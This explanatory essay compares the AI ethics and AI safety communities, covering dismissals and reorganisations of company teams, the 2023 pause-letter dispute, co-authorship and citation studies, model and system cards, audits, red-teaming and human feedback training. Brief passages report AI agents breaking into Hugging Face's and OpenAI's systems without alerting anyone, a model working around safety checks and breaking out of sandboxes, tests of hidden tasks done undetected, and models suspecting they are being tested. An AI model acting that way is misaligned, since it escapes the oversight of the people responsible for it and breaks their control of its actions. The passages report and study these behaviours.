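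Each of the three described a different reason for their dismissal. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report, Korbak recalls hearing that it was because of how he had communicated with METR. Balesni recalls hearing that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang was dismissed over access to an executive's email, which she said she had once needed for work and could not get the IT department to remove afterwards. Korbak wrote that he got nothing in writing and that, in any case, "talking to METR was my job", as The Indian Express reported in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

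OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with outside evaluators. In a statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders say the breach of trust went "beyond what's outlined in the letter" the three had published, and that OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

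The researchers' explanation is plausible because they had been objecting to new model designs that could speed up progress while making AI harder to understand or control. But OpenAI had an ordinary commercial reason to protect those designs. Even Anthropic, which gave METR staff "employee-like access" the same month, told its employees not to share model architectures with them. The disappearing messages don't show which side is right, since people use them both to hide leaks and for everyday privacy. The main questions are whether the three shared anything without permission, and whether OpenAI would have treated a less outspoken employee the same way. OpenAI has not published enough for an outsider to answer either question.

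In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, to keep its models monitorable and to protect open discussion. They also wanted clear rules on how employees may work with external safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. The researchers had feared the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR, but in November it announced agreements with METR and three other assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

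Their other fear, that colleagues would now keep quiet, is harder to check. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI's current staff had not commented on the case. They may have been afraid or known something that outsiders didn't.

### Google moves a mixed team out of DeepMind

In early September 2026, Google moved its AI responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. The move affected both ethics and safety work, because the team tests models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studies chatbots' psychological effects on users.

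Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* summarises the Wall Street Journal's report on how staff reacted to the shakeup. Some feared that their research would become less independent. Others expected to lose touch with the developers of Gemini, Google's main AI model, and therefore miss the right questions to ask. Several asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused.

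Google said bringing its responsibility teams closer together would strengthen their influence on the safety of its models. Helen King, the vice-president in charge of the team, said its work would not change and it would keep its staff numbers, computing resources and access to DeepMind. She also promised to keep supporting the publication of its research, according to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), a Russian news item based on reporting by Quartz.

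The staff were worried about the future, and none of these reports describes a product the team had tried to stop. If King keeps her promises, the move may make little difference. Still, a team that reports to the company's lobbyists could be pressured over findings that would interest a regulator, much as Kokotajlo described at OpenAI.

### Do companies remove people who slow them down?

If this were the usual explanation, the teams that were cut would have a record of opposing products, and the cuts would come when the company was in a hurry. Microsoft's case fits best, because Montgomery told the team about the pressure to release OpenAI's models. The case of the three OpenAI researchers also fits, because they opposed designs that could have made models more capable. Gebru's paper delayed no launch, but it criticised a technology that was becoming central to Google's business.

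The explanation works less well for Superalignment. Leike's team worked mainly on future systems and could lose computing power to other teams without delaying a product. The public record also doesn't connect Bakalar's departure or the end of Mission Alignment to a dispute over a launch.

The companies' own explanation is that specialists work better inside product teams. If that is the reason, staff should move closer to the people who build the models, and most should keep their jobs. Meta in 2023 and OpenAI's Preparedness team fit this well. Microsoft's transfer of most of its team in 2022 also fits, but its layoff of the rest in 2023 does not. The explanation does not fit the case of OpenAI's only ethicist, because she had already left and could not be moved to a product team.

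Google's record is the hardest to reconcile with this explanation. In April 2024 it moved some Responsible AI teams from its research division into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", as it said in *Building for our AI future*. In 2026 it moved a responsibility team out of DeepMind and said this would strengthen safety too. The two moves may not have involved the same people, and each may have made sense at the time. But a justification that a company gives for moving staff in opposite directions is weak evidence of its reasons.

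The two explanations can both be true, as they apparently were at Microsoft, where Montgomery gave both in one meeting. Moving specialists into a product team may improve their work and also make them easier to overrule.

Some of these events may be routine, since technology companies often reorganise. The Next Web cites a Business Insider count of twelve executives, including the chief operating officer, who had left OpenAI by August 2026. Journalists are also more likely to write about a safety team that closes than one that continues. A fair test would compare how often companies close ethics and safety teams with how often they close other teams of similar size.

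Embedding cannot explain the dismissals of individuals, and in most of these cases the company cited confidential information. Google accused Mitchell of taking documents. OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak, though he said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Three more people were dismissed in 2026. Companies have secrets worth protecting, but people who investigate their employer or work with outside evaluators have to handle sensitive material for their jobs, so a company that wants to dismiss one of them can probably find a rule that person has broken. Clear written rules would protect both sides, which is presumably why the three people dismissed in 2026 asked for them.

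### Separate teams or embedded specialists?

Embedding ethics specialists in engineering teams has some merit, whatever the companies' motives. Sanna Ali's interviewees found that a separate team often arrives too late to change much. According to The Next Web, a central team can also become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them. A specialist who works beside the engineers learns about problems sooner and can suggest fixes while they are still easy to make.

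The main argument for a separate team is independence. Suppose a cybersecurity specialist finds, two weeks before a launch, that a model can break into corporate networks. If she works for the product team, she may have spotted the problem months earlier, but her manager's targets depend on the launch. If she works for a separate team, her manager can support her without hurting his own targets. A separate team can also look at several risks together. A model that is only fairly good at hacking and copying itself might be dangerous because it can do both.

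Some evidence from OpenAI suggests that a company can still exercise restraint after splitting up a team. In August 2026, after the Preparedness changes, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra would reach the company's highest level of concern for cybersecurity. It moved parts of its testing into more isolated environments and considered stricter limits on who could use the model. However, OpenAI hasn't said who made the decision, so either the new arrangement or the old team's rules may explain its caution.

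A company can also put specialists inside product teams but have them report to somebody outside those teams. OpenAI describes roughly this arrangement when it says that its research leaders all report to the head of safety. The arrangement's value depends on whether the head of safety can stop a launch, which an organisation chart doesn't show. Ethics teams at other companies were separate and still had to beg product managers for changes, so separating a team without giving it authority doesn't help much.

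### Who defended whom?

Nearly 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,300 people outside the company signed a letter of protest in support of Gebru. Few prominent AI safety researchers seem to have joined in, and some effective altruists have since called this a missed opportunity. They argue that speaking up would have required little sacrifice and might have made ethics researchers less hostile later.

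Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, worked at Google throughout the dispute and left in 2023 to warn that AI could take over. When CNN asked him about Gebru and other earlier critics, he said that their concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Meredith Whittaker, who had helped to organise protests at Google and now runs the Signal Foundation, told Fast Company that Hinton had not shown up when Gebru and Mitchell were taking real risks. Hinton was not a safety researcher in 2020, so his conduct then is weak evidence of what safety researchers thought. But his answer to CNN probably confirmed what many ethics researchers already believed about people who worry about existential risk.

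Support for the safety staff also seems to have come mostly from within the safety community. The signatories of the 2024 letter were current or former employees of OpenAI and DeepMind. The people Mowshowitz quotes in defence of the three researchers include former OpenAI employees and AI safety campaigners. Ethics researchers have been much less visible in these disputes, though some may have offered support in private.

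The ethics and safety staff in these disputes wanted similar things from their employers. Gebru asked who had objected to her paper and on what grounds. Korbak complained that nobody would tell him what he had said to METR that was wrong, or when he had said it. A rule requiring companies to give such reasons in writing would have helped both, and people could support it without agreeing about existential risk.

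## How far apart are the ethics and safety communities?

The two communities mostly work apart. In one study of 3,555 papers, about 95% barely discussed the other field. Open attacks are rare in academic papers, although some well-known researchers have criticised the other side in public for a decade. The distance matters for AI safety because methods and arguments can't easily spread between the fields if neither side reads the other's work.

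### What ethics researchers object to

Ethics researchers object that AI is already harming people while safety researchers worry about disasters that may never happen. Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, argued in 2016 that such worries were "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today".

A more serious objection from ethics researchers is that safety researchers treat a question of power as a technical one. Suppose a warehouse company uses AI to time its staff and cut the pay of slow workers. An alignment researcher could make the system follow the company's instructions perfectly, and the workers would be no better off, because the company intends the harm. Ethics researchers also argue that talking about AI as an agent with its own aims draws attention away from the people who build and sell it.

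*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects the grievances of both sides. Emily Bender, for example, wrote in 2023 that elites worry about extinction because they are unlikely to suffer from AI unless everyone else does first. Other critics describe safety researchers as a closed group, mostly highly educated white men from affluent backgrounds, who assign probabilities to catastrophes without evidence. Some trace the whole field to eugenics through movements such as transhumanism and longtermism, the view that people in the far future matter as much as people alive today.

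The eugenics charge is the weakest of these, since the history of an idea has no bearing on whether a capable AI could escape human control. The objection about power is much stronger, because it would still hold if loss of control were likely. But it doesn't make alignment a waste of effort, because the warehouse staff would also suffer from a system that nobody, including their employer, could control.

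### What safety researchers object to

In August 2022, Vox reported that many people in alignment saw much of the ethics work at leading AI laboratories as "glorified public relations" that spared companies embarrassment and left the course of AI development unchanged. Even sincere ethics work can leave that course unchanged, because a company could remove the bias from all its products and still build a system that nobody can control. Bristow and colleagues report that some safety researchers worry that dealing only with harms such as bias might be like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

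Ethics researchers make much the same criticism of companies. Meredith Whittaker tweeted in July 2020 that she had an AI ethics joke, but PR, legal and the Department of Defense had to approve it first. The interviews with ethics staff support the claim that their work often changed little, but this was usually because they lacked authority, and many were plainly sincere. Alignment researchers accuse one another of the same thing. According to Vox, some think their colleagues are making AI more powerful and calling it safety.

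Another complaint is that critics mock safety researchers instead of answering them. Bristow and colleagues cite critics who called language models "spicy autocorrect" and described the fear of extinction as a fetish or a pseudo-religion. This mockery has been harder to defend since 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face and of OpenAI itself without alerting anyone. The incident showed that AI systems can act outside their developers' control, though it doesn't make extinction likely.

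Some people on the safety side accept part of the ethics community's criticism. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in 2022 that some people working on very advanced AI "tend to ignore, minimize, or just not consider" the harms of systems already in use.

In February 2021, on the day Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, a Google employee posted *Google's Ethical AI team and AI Safety* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers. The post argues that the dismissals of the team's leaders were bad news for safety. The employee had little interest in the team's work on energy use, but expected that aligning an AI would make it perform worse on some measure and that a middle manager would therefore resist. Someone inside the company would need enough standing to push the change through. The employee had seen the Ethical AI team as the best hope for this, but thought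 that hope looked naive after Google removed its leaders.

Other users were reluctant to discuss this. One said people were downvoting the post because the dismissals belonged to the "culture war" and had nothing to do with alignment. A Microsoft employee who did not work on AI doubted that ethics teams would ever champion alignment. The employee wrote that Microsoft's leaders worried that AI would make mistakes, while people on the forum worried that it would be too good at pursuing the wrong goal. Someone replied that these were often the same problem. A few comments on one forum are weak evidence, but they are consistent with how few prominent safety researchers spoke up for Timnit Gebru.

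### The pause letter of 2023

The best-known clash between the two sides began in March 2023 with the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. It also asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds" that might eventually replace them. The letter has more than 31,000 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI.

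The first source in the letter's notes was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the paper at the centre of Gebru's dispute with Google. Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and their co-author Angelina McMillan-Major did not welcome the citation. They replied on 31 March through DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded after leaving Google. They wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms AI was already causing, and named three:

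- companies exploiting workers and taking data without permission to make products that enrich a few firms;
- a flood of synthetic text and images that spreads prejudice and makes information less reliable;
- the concentration of power in a few hands.

They also objected to the picture of AI as a "powerful digital mind". In their view, this picture exaggerates what the systems can do, encourages people to trust the output, and hides the builders' responsibility. Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

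The Future of Life Institute answered critics the same day in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It said it was deeply concerned about discrimination, misinformation, lost jobs and concentrated economic power, and had supported laws against some of these harms. It also said it did not think anyone had to choose between present and future risks.

Each side was partly right. The letter mentioned propaganda and automated jobs and recommended watermarks on synthetic media, so "none" was too strong. But it did not mention exploited workers or stolen data, and most of its urgency came from the prospect of losing control of civilisation.

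The two groups' practical demands were closer than their tone suggests. Both wanted regulation, labels on synthetic media and legal responsibility for developers. Both also wrote that unelected technology leaders should not make decisions about AI, but they disagreed about who should. The institute wanted laboratories to write safety rules with independent experts and outside auditors. Gebru and her colleagues wanted a say for the people AI affects most, such as migrants under automated border surveillance, gig workers, artists, and the workers who filter disturbing output from AI systems.

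Two months later, more than 350 people signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority (Goudarzi, 2023). They included Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The executives' signatures probably deepened the suspicion among ethics researchers, since warning that a product could end the world also advertises its power. Still, some people were already trying to combine the two agendas. In October 2023, the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, published a joint letter calling for three American policies to address both present harms and emerging threats.

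### Who writes papers with whom

Public quarrels involve few people, so Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the distance between ordinary researchers in the two communities. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those with at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to remove papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442.

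Roytburg and Miller classified a paper as pure safety if it matched only safety keywords, pure ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and mixed if it matched both. They labelled each author in the same way, using all of that author's papers combined. They then drew a network linking any two people who had written a paper together, leaving out authors with only one paper.

Roytburg and Miller's main measure is homophily, the share of co-authorship links that join two people in the same field. They found 83.1%, compared with the roughly 50% expected if two equally large groups chose co-authors at random.

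That figure probably exaggerates the separation. An author counts as pure safety only if all their papers are pure safety papers. Any coauthor therefore has at least one safety paper and can't be a pure ethics author. If Roytburg and Miller applied their labels strictly, the two pure groups could be connected only through mixed authors. They checked their result by shuffling the labels at random, but this doesn't remove the problem, because a shuffled label no longer depends on what the author wrote.

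The overall figure is also higher than the figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%), so it can't be an average of the two. It probably also counts links between mixed authors as links within a group, which would make it a poor measure of how often people stay within safety or within ethics.

Roytburg and Miller's other main result is that a few people account for most of the connections between the two fields. In their abstract, they attribute more than 85% of these connections to 5% of papers, but their detailed results are about authors. Chains of co-authors link the fields. For example, a safety researcher may have written with someone who has also written with an ethics researcher. The 5% of authors with the most collaborators appear on 88.1% of the shortest chains between the fields. However, when the ethics and safety labels were shuffled at random, the figure was still 86.4%.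 Most academic networks depend on a few prolific people, and the divide between ethics and safety adds less than two percentage points.

Within five steps along these chains, 23.6% of pairs of safety authors could reach each other, compared with 16.9% of pairs with one author from each field and 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors. A typical ethics researcher was therefore slightly closer to safety researchers than to other ethics researchers. The two fields seem more like a tightly connected safety network beside a loosely connected ethics network than two groups closed off from each other.

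The keywords can also put papers on the wrong side. "Explainability" and "AI transparency" are on the safety list, while plain "transparency" is on the ethics list. A paper about explaining loan refusals to applicants could count as safety work because of one word. In a test, the safety keywords let through 41.3% of the papers they should have rejected, and the ethics keywords let through 56%, which is why Roytburg and Miller added the language model. Its decisions matched one human checker's in 109 of 120 cases and the other's in 113, so it probably removed most of the irrelevant papers. But it was used only to choose which papers to keep, and their classification as safety or ethics still depended on the keywords.

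Conference papers also leave out much of the safety community. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who post their results on the Alignment Forum or its parent site, LessWrong, because even a fast conference takes about three months. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. A typical answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. These researchers are missing from the network, so in this respect the study may make the fields look closer than they are.

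### What the papers say about the other field

Co-authorship doesn't show what researchers think of each other. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines what they write. The 1,775 ethics papers it covers are the full output of the two main AI ethics conferences since 2018. The 1,780 safety papers come from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, and include work that no journal or conference has reviewed.

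A language model, GPT-6 Luna, read each paper and gave it two scores from 1 to 4. The score for engagement measures how seriously the authors discuss the other field's positions, or the tension between the fields. The score for integration measures how far they combine the two fields' ideas. Counting 3 or 4 as high gives four modes:

| Mode | What the authors do | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
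| Radical confrontation | Discuss the other field in order to reject its approach | 1.48% | 0.34% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Include the other field's concerns without discussing its positions | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | Discuss the disagreements and look for common ground | 1.19% | 2.14% |
| Disengagement | None of these | 96.0% | 94.8% |

Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the papers, and the other three modes account for the remaining 163. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field.

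Confrontation is more than four times as common in ethics papers, but the numbers are small, at 26 ethics papers and six safety papers. In one of the ethics papers, the authors argue that fears of losing control assume abilities that real systems often lack. The comparison is also uneven because ethics conferences publish social criticism, so an attack on safety research fits there, while a paper from a safety laboratory is more likely to report an experiment. Safety researchers who dislike ethics work can say so elsewhere. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) places the quarrel on social media, at conferences and in public bets between researchers, none of which the sample included.

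The 95.4% figure calls for even more caution, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the disagreement, but their scores can't show whether a researcher refused. A researcher who studies how a model stores facts has no particular reason to discuss exploited workers, but would still count as disengaged.

Their own results suggest that much of the disengagement comes from specialisation. About 20% of the disengaged papers deal with making models robust against attack, compared with none of the bridging or confrontational papers. Authors who discuss the other field mostly write about values and how to govern AI. About 31% of the bridging papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones. Specialists in any two neighbouring fields might ignore each other just as often. Without a comparison, such as how often papers on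 computer vision discuss speech recognition, it is unclear whether 95.4% is unusual.

The classification is also uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 of the model's decisions and at first agreed with them only moderately. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they found those reasons persuasive, so the higher figures are not an independent check.

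They examined only 100 of the papers that the model had classified as disengaged. If just 2% of that whole group were misclassified, the model missed about 67 papers, which is a lot compared with the 163 it found. Even so, disengagement would remain by far the most common mode.

### Are company researchers different?

Neither study shows how far apart the two communities are inside companies, because neither separates company staff from academics in its main results. This gap is important because a company's ethics and safety researchers may share a building, a review process or a manager, and so might work together more than academics do. They might also write less about each other, because their employer approves what they publish.

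The closest evidence is *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), for which Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 ethics and safety researchers and interviewed 17. They asked about research with human participants, such as interviews and behavioural experiments. Technical researchers tended to value this research less and to work less often with other disciplines, although several criticised their own field for reducing complicated harms to a single score.

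This suggests that training and methods keep people apart at least as much as beliefs about extinction do. But about 71% of those surveyed worked at universities, and only one of the 17 interviewees worked in industry. Most came through a conference meant to bring the two fields together, so the sample probably leaves out the people least interested in that.

### Are there really two camps?

Several researchers think the picture of two camps is itself part of the problem. In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote of "two seemingly separate communities", one working on near-term issues and the other on long-term ones. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, replied that these labels run together four different questions:

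- **Capabilities:** does the research concern today's systems or much more advanced ones?
- **Impacts:** does it concern effects now or far in the future?
- **Certainty:** are the problems well understood or speculative?
- **Extremity:** does it cover harms of every size or only the very large ones?

Each of these questions is a matter of degree, and the answer to one doesn't always match the answer to another. Hiring software is already in use, but it could make inequality worse for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that researchers were neglecting problems like this because the problems belonged to neither camp.

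The labels also lead people to argue about the wrong thing. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligent AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on superintelligent AI coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about whether anyone could usefully work on the problem yet.

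Bristow and colleagues agree that the camps are largely a stereotype, but they still see real differences. The main one, in their view, is how likely people think AI is to escape control. Safety researchers generally expect that developers will eventually be able to build an AI that does, while ethics researchers consider the chance negligible or nonexistent in the foreseeable future. The two sides also tend to have different values. Safety researchers usually want to protect as many people as possible, including future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to those who are worst off now.

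The two communities are much closer on other questions. Both distrust technology companies, blame competition for careless development and want stronger regulation. Many people also hold views that fit neither stereotype. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher but not an ethics researcher, compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

The data partly support this criticism. Only 9.5% of Roytburg and Miller's papers matched keywords from both fields, which is consistent with two camps. But 51% of the authors in their network matched keywords from both fields when all their papers were counted. Some of those matches must come from ambiguous keywords, and authors with many papers are more likely to match both lists by accident. Even so, about half the authors may belong to both camps, which makes it hard to describe the two as separate.

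The content of safety research doesn't fit the old labels either. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), found a large amount of mostly peer-reviewed safety work on practical problems with current systems. They warned that presenting safety as a field about extinction could put off people who care about safe systems but doubt predictions of extinction.

The two large studies can't show how many camps there are, because both sorted their data into ethics and safety before measuring the gap. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also left out "sociotechnical AI safety", which brings social science into safety research and might have formed a third group. A better test would use software to find clusters of co-authors without any labels, then look at what the people in each cluster study.

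By autumn 2026 the wider debate was no longer between just two camps. In September, NPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* listed AI ethics as one faction alongside people who want to accelerate AI, right-wing populists, "safetyists", effective altruists, and people who regard AI as a powerful but normal technology. NPR named Gebru as a leading voice of the ethics faction and described its complaint in much the same terms as in 2023, that talk of a future superintelligence distracts from present harms. Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, who agree on little else, appeared at the same conference to call for restrictions on AI.

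The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* sorted the leading figures by whether they wanted to slow AI down or speed it up. Many ethics and safety researchers would be on the same side of that question. The Future of Life Institute has also moved closer to the views of its old critics. Its Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 warns that companies are replacing people and concentrating power in unaccountable institutions. Gebru and her colleagues had accused the institute of ignoring similar problems three years earlier.

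## Where has ethics work helped safety work, and the reverse?

Ethics work's best-documented contribution to safety work is the model card, a short description of a model and its faults. Members of Google's Ethical AI team and their colleagues proposed it in 2018, and the long risk reports that companies now publish with their most capable models grew out of it. In the other direction, safety researchers helped develop training on human feedback, which companies use to make chatbots less offensive. Both fields also use similar audits and red-teaming, but the evidence that one borrowed these from the other is weaker, partly because both could have learned from older industries.

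### From model cards to system cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a record of one or two pages, much like the datasheets that come with electronic components. At the time, a company that bought a face recognition model learned little about how well it worked, or for whom. Errors generally came to light only once a system was in use, as when Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, discovered that commercial systems failed to detect her face. The most important part of the record was a set of test results for each group of people and for combinations of groups, because a model can do well for women overall and for Black people overall but badly for Black women.

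OpenAI adopted model cards within a year or so, and named the Google paper as the inspiration for its November 2019 card for the language model GPT-2. Companies then widened the cards to cover the system around the model, including filters and rules of use. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising this step, on the grounds that risk depends on the whole product and its data. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, acknowledges model cards as an inspiration and covers both social bias and the risk that a model might seek power. Anthropic also cited the Google paper in its July 2023 card for its Claude models.

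These acknowledgements show that safety researchers took the card format from ethics work, though they would probably have published test results in some form anyway. The terms "model card" and "system card" now overlap. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many "model cards" discuss whole systems, and vice versa.

### A model card and a system card compared

One of the two sample cards in the Google paper describes a model that detects smiles in photographs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, is more than 200 pages long. It doesn't follow the Google paper's nine-section layout, but it has counterparts to most of those sections.

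| Section of a model card | Smile detector | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, version and type of network | Developer, date and versions, but no size or architecture in the introduction |
| Intended use | Adding cartoon smiles to photos or helping blind people, but not reading emotions | A link to a separate policy on prohibited and high-risk uses |
| Factors | Age and gender tested; skin type, lighting and camera listed as relevant | Varies by test, for example language, age, race or disability |
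| Metrics | Four error rates | Many, such as the share of harmful requests that the model handles safely |
| Evaluation data | A public set of celebrity photos | Many public and internal tests |
| Training data | Another part of the same photo set | A paragraph on broad types of source |
| Quantitative analyses | Error rates by age, by gender and by both together | Mostly overall scores, set beside those of earlier models |
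| Ethical considerations | The photos show public figures | Sections on child safety, self-harm, bias and elections |
| Caveats and recommendations | No data on race, and only two genders | Limitations discussed test by test |

The biggest loss is the breakdown of results by group. For the smile detector, this breakdown showed that the model wrongly labeled older men as smiling much more often than it did other people.

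Anthropic tests for social bias with a standard set of questions called BBQ. One question describes a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old at a book club and asks who was forgetful. The right answer is "unknown" unless the text gives a reason to choose. Mythos 5.1 got 100% of the ambiguous questions right. On questions with enough information to answer, it got 89.9% right, up from 84.1% for its predecessor. Its bias scores were close to zero on both kinds. These are good results, but Anthropic gives a single figure for age, race, gender, disability and class combined. A score near zero could mean that the model has no bias, or that errors in favour of one stereotype cancel out errors against another.

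The system card also covers subjects that the original does not. Anthropic judges that the model could help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It reports that the model occasionally worked around safety checks during internal use, in fewer than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored. The card also includes tests of whether the model can complete a hidden task without being caught, and an assessment of the model's welfare. The alignment assessment takes up 49 pages and the welfare assessment 27, while the BBQ results take up three.

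A newsletter article, *The Claude 4 System Card is a Wild Read*, argues that cards were supposed to work like nutrition labels but that competition has turned them into reports on safety testing. The criticism is partly fair, because readers now learn far more than before about what a model might do but very little about how the company made it. For safety, though, knowing what a model might do is probably more useful.

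Cards help safety most when outsiders can use them to challenge a company's conclusions. In November 2026 Anthropic wrote in the card for its next model, Mythos 5.2, that using the model internally did not double the pace of its AI research. A doubling would have crossed a threshold in its safety policy. Because the figures were public, Zvi Mowshowitz could object in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the estimated speed-up was 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, so Anthropic could not rule out a doubling. The day after the release, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, but based this on what it expected from future models.

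Mitchell and colleagues warned in 2018 that the usefulness of a model card depends on the integrity of the people who write it. Some companies don't publish one. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026), a paper on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, checked 14 widely used image and video generators. Several, including Midjourney and Grok Imagine, had no public card. Of the public cards, only those for OpenAI's Sora models had sections on child safety. The companies may still have had safeguards that they did not describe.

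A card can also go out of date when other people modify the model, which is common if the developer lets anyone download it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a "Safety Card" for such models, with a checklist for repeating the safety tests after each change and comparing the results with the original. The paper that included the smile detector card raised similar concerns about changing models. Its other sample card showed that an early version of Google's toxic comment detector did badly on sentences with words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and that a later version did much better.

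### Internal audits and safety evaluations

In 2020 Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who co-wrote the model card paper, published a procedure with colleagues, most of them at Google, for auditing an algorithm before launch. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* divides the audit into five stages. The auditors decide what to examine and whom the system might harm, find out who is responsible for each part, collect the documents (including a model card), test the system, and weigh the results against the company's principles. Much of the procedure came from industries such as aerospace and medical devices. One borrowed technique, failure modes and effects analysis, lists the ways each part of a system could fail and ranks them by likelihood and severity.

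A modern safety evaluation follows similar steps. For biological weapons, Anthropic describes the threat, sets thresholds, has people and software test the model, and decides which safeguards a release needs. It also asks outside groups to run their own tests. Safety researchers may not have learned this method from Raji and her colleagues, though. They could have copied it directly from aerospace engineers, who had worked this way for decades.

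Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find the same kind of overlap in the research literature. Ethics papers propose bias audits and datasheets, while safety papers propose risk assessments and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. They warn that when the two fields work in parallel, researchers in one can "rediscover" the other's tools without citing or learning from the earlier work.

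Safety evaluators must also account for models that suspect they are being tested, which the 2020 audit did not need to consider. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic admits that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, so it also monitors the models during training, reviews records of internal use and studies their inner workings. Auditors who check chatbots for bias may soon need these techniques too, in which case safety work would help ethics work.

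### Red-teaming, from insults to weapons

Red-teaming came to AI from the military and from computer security. Mitchell and colleagues recommended "adversarial testing", by technical and non-technical people, as a companion to model cards. Researchers at AI companies then began red-teaming language models on a large scale in 2022. Ethan Perez and colleagues at DeepMind had one language model write questions for another and collected tens of thousands of offensive replies. Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic paid crowd workers to provoke chatbots into harmful answers and released nearly 39,000 of these attempts for other researchers.

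Companies then recruited specialists. OpenAI had more than 50 experts, in fields from fairness to cybersecurity, examine GPT-4 before its release in 2023. In July of that year, Anthropic described tests in which biosecurity experts tried to extract dangerous knowledge from its models, and it referred to its earlier work with crowd workers. The basic routine was still to choose a harm, find people who could recognise it, record which attacks worked, and try to make the model resist them. But these tests needed experts, because ordinary people who can recognise an insult can't tell whether instructions for growing a virus would work. The results are also harder to share, because a published list of successful attacks could help a terrorist.

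So Anthropic, at least, did extend the method from offensive output to dangerous capabilities. It is less clear that safety work got the method from ethics work. Anthropic's founders were worried about severe risks from the start, and its researchers treated harmful language partly as practice for controlling more capable systems. Anthropic now reports both kinds of test together. Its card for Mythos 5.1 includes attempts to obtain advice on self-harm, plant hidden instructions in web pages, and make the model write malicious software.

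### Training on human feedback

Ethics work adopted human feedback training from safety work. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, wanted to train systems on goals that nobody could write down as a formula. They asked people which of two short clips of a system's behaviour they preferred, and repeated this with many pairs. They trained a second model to predict these choices, then trained the system to get high scores from that model.

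The same procedure works for chatbots. People compare two answers to a question, and the second model, called a reward model, learns to give each answer a score. If answer A scores r(A) and answer B scores r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is:

1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

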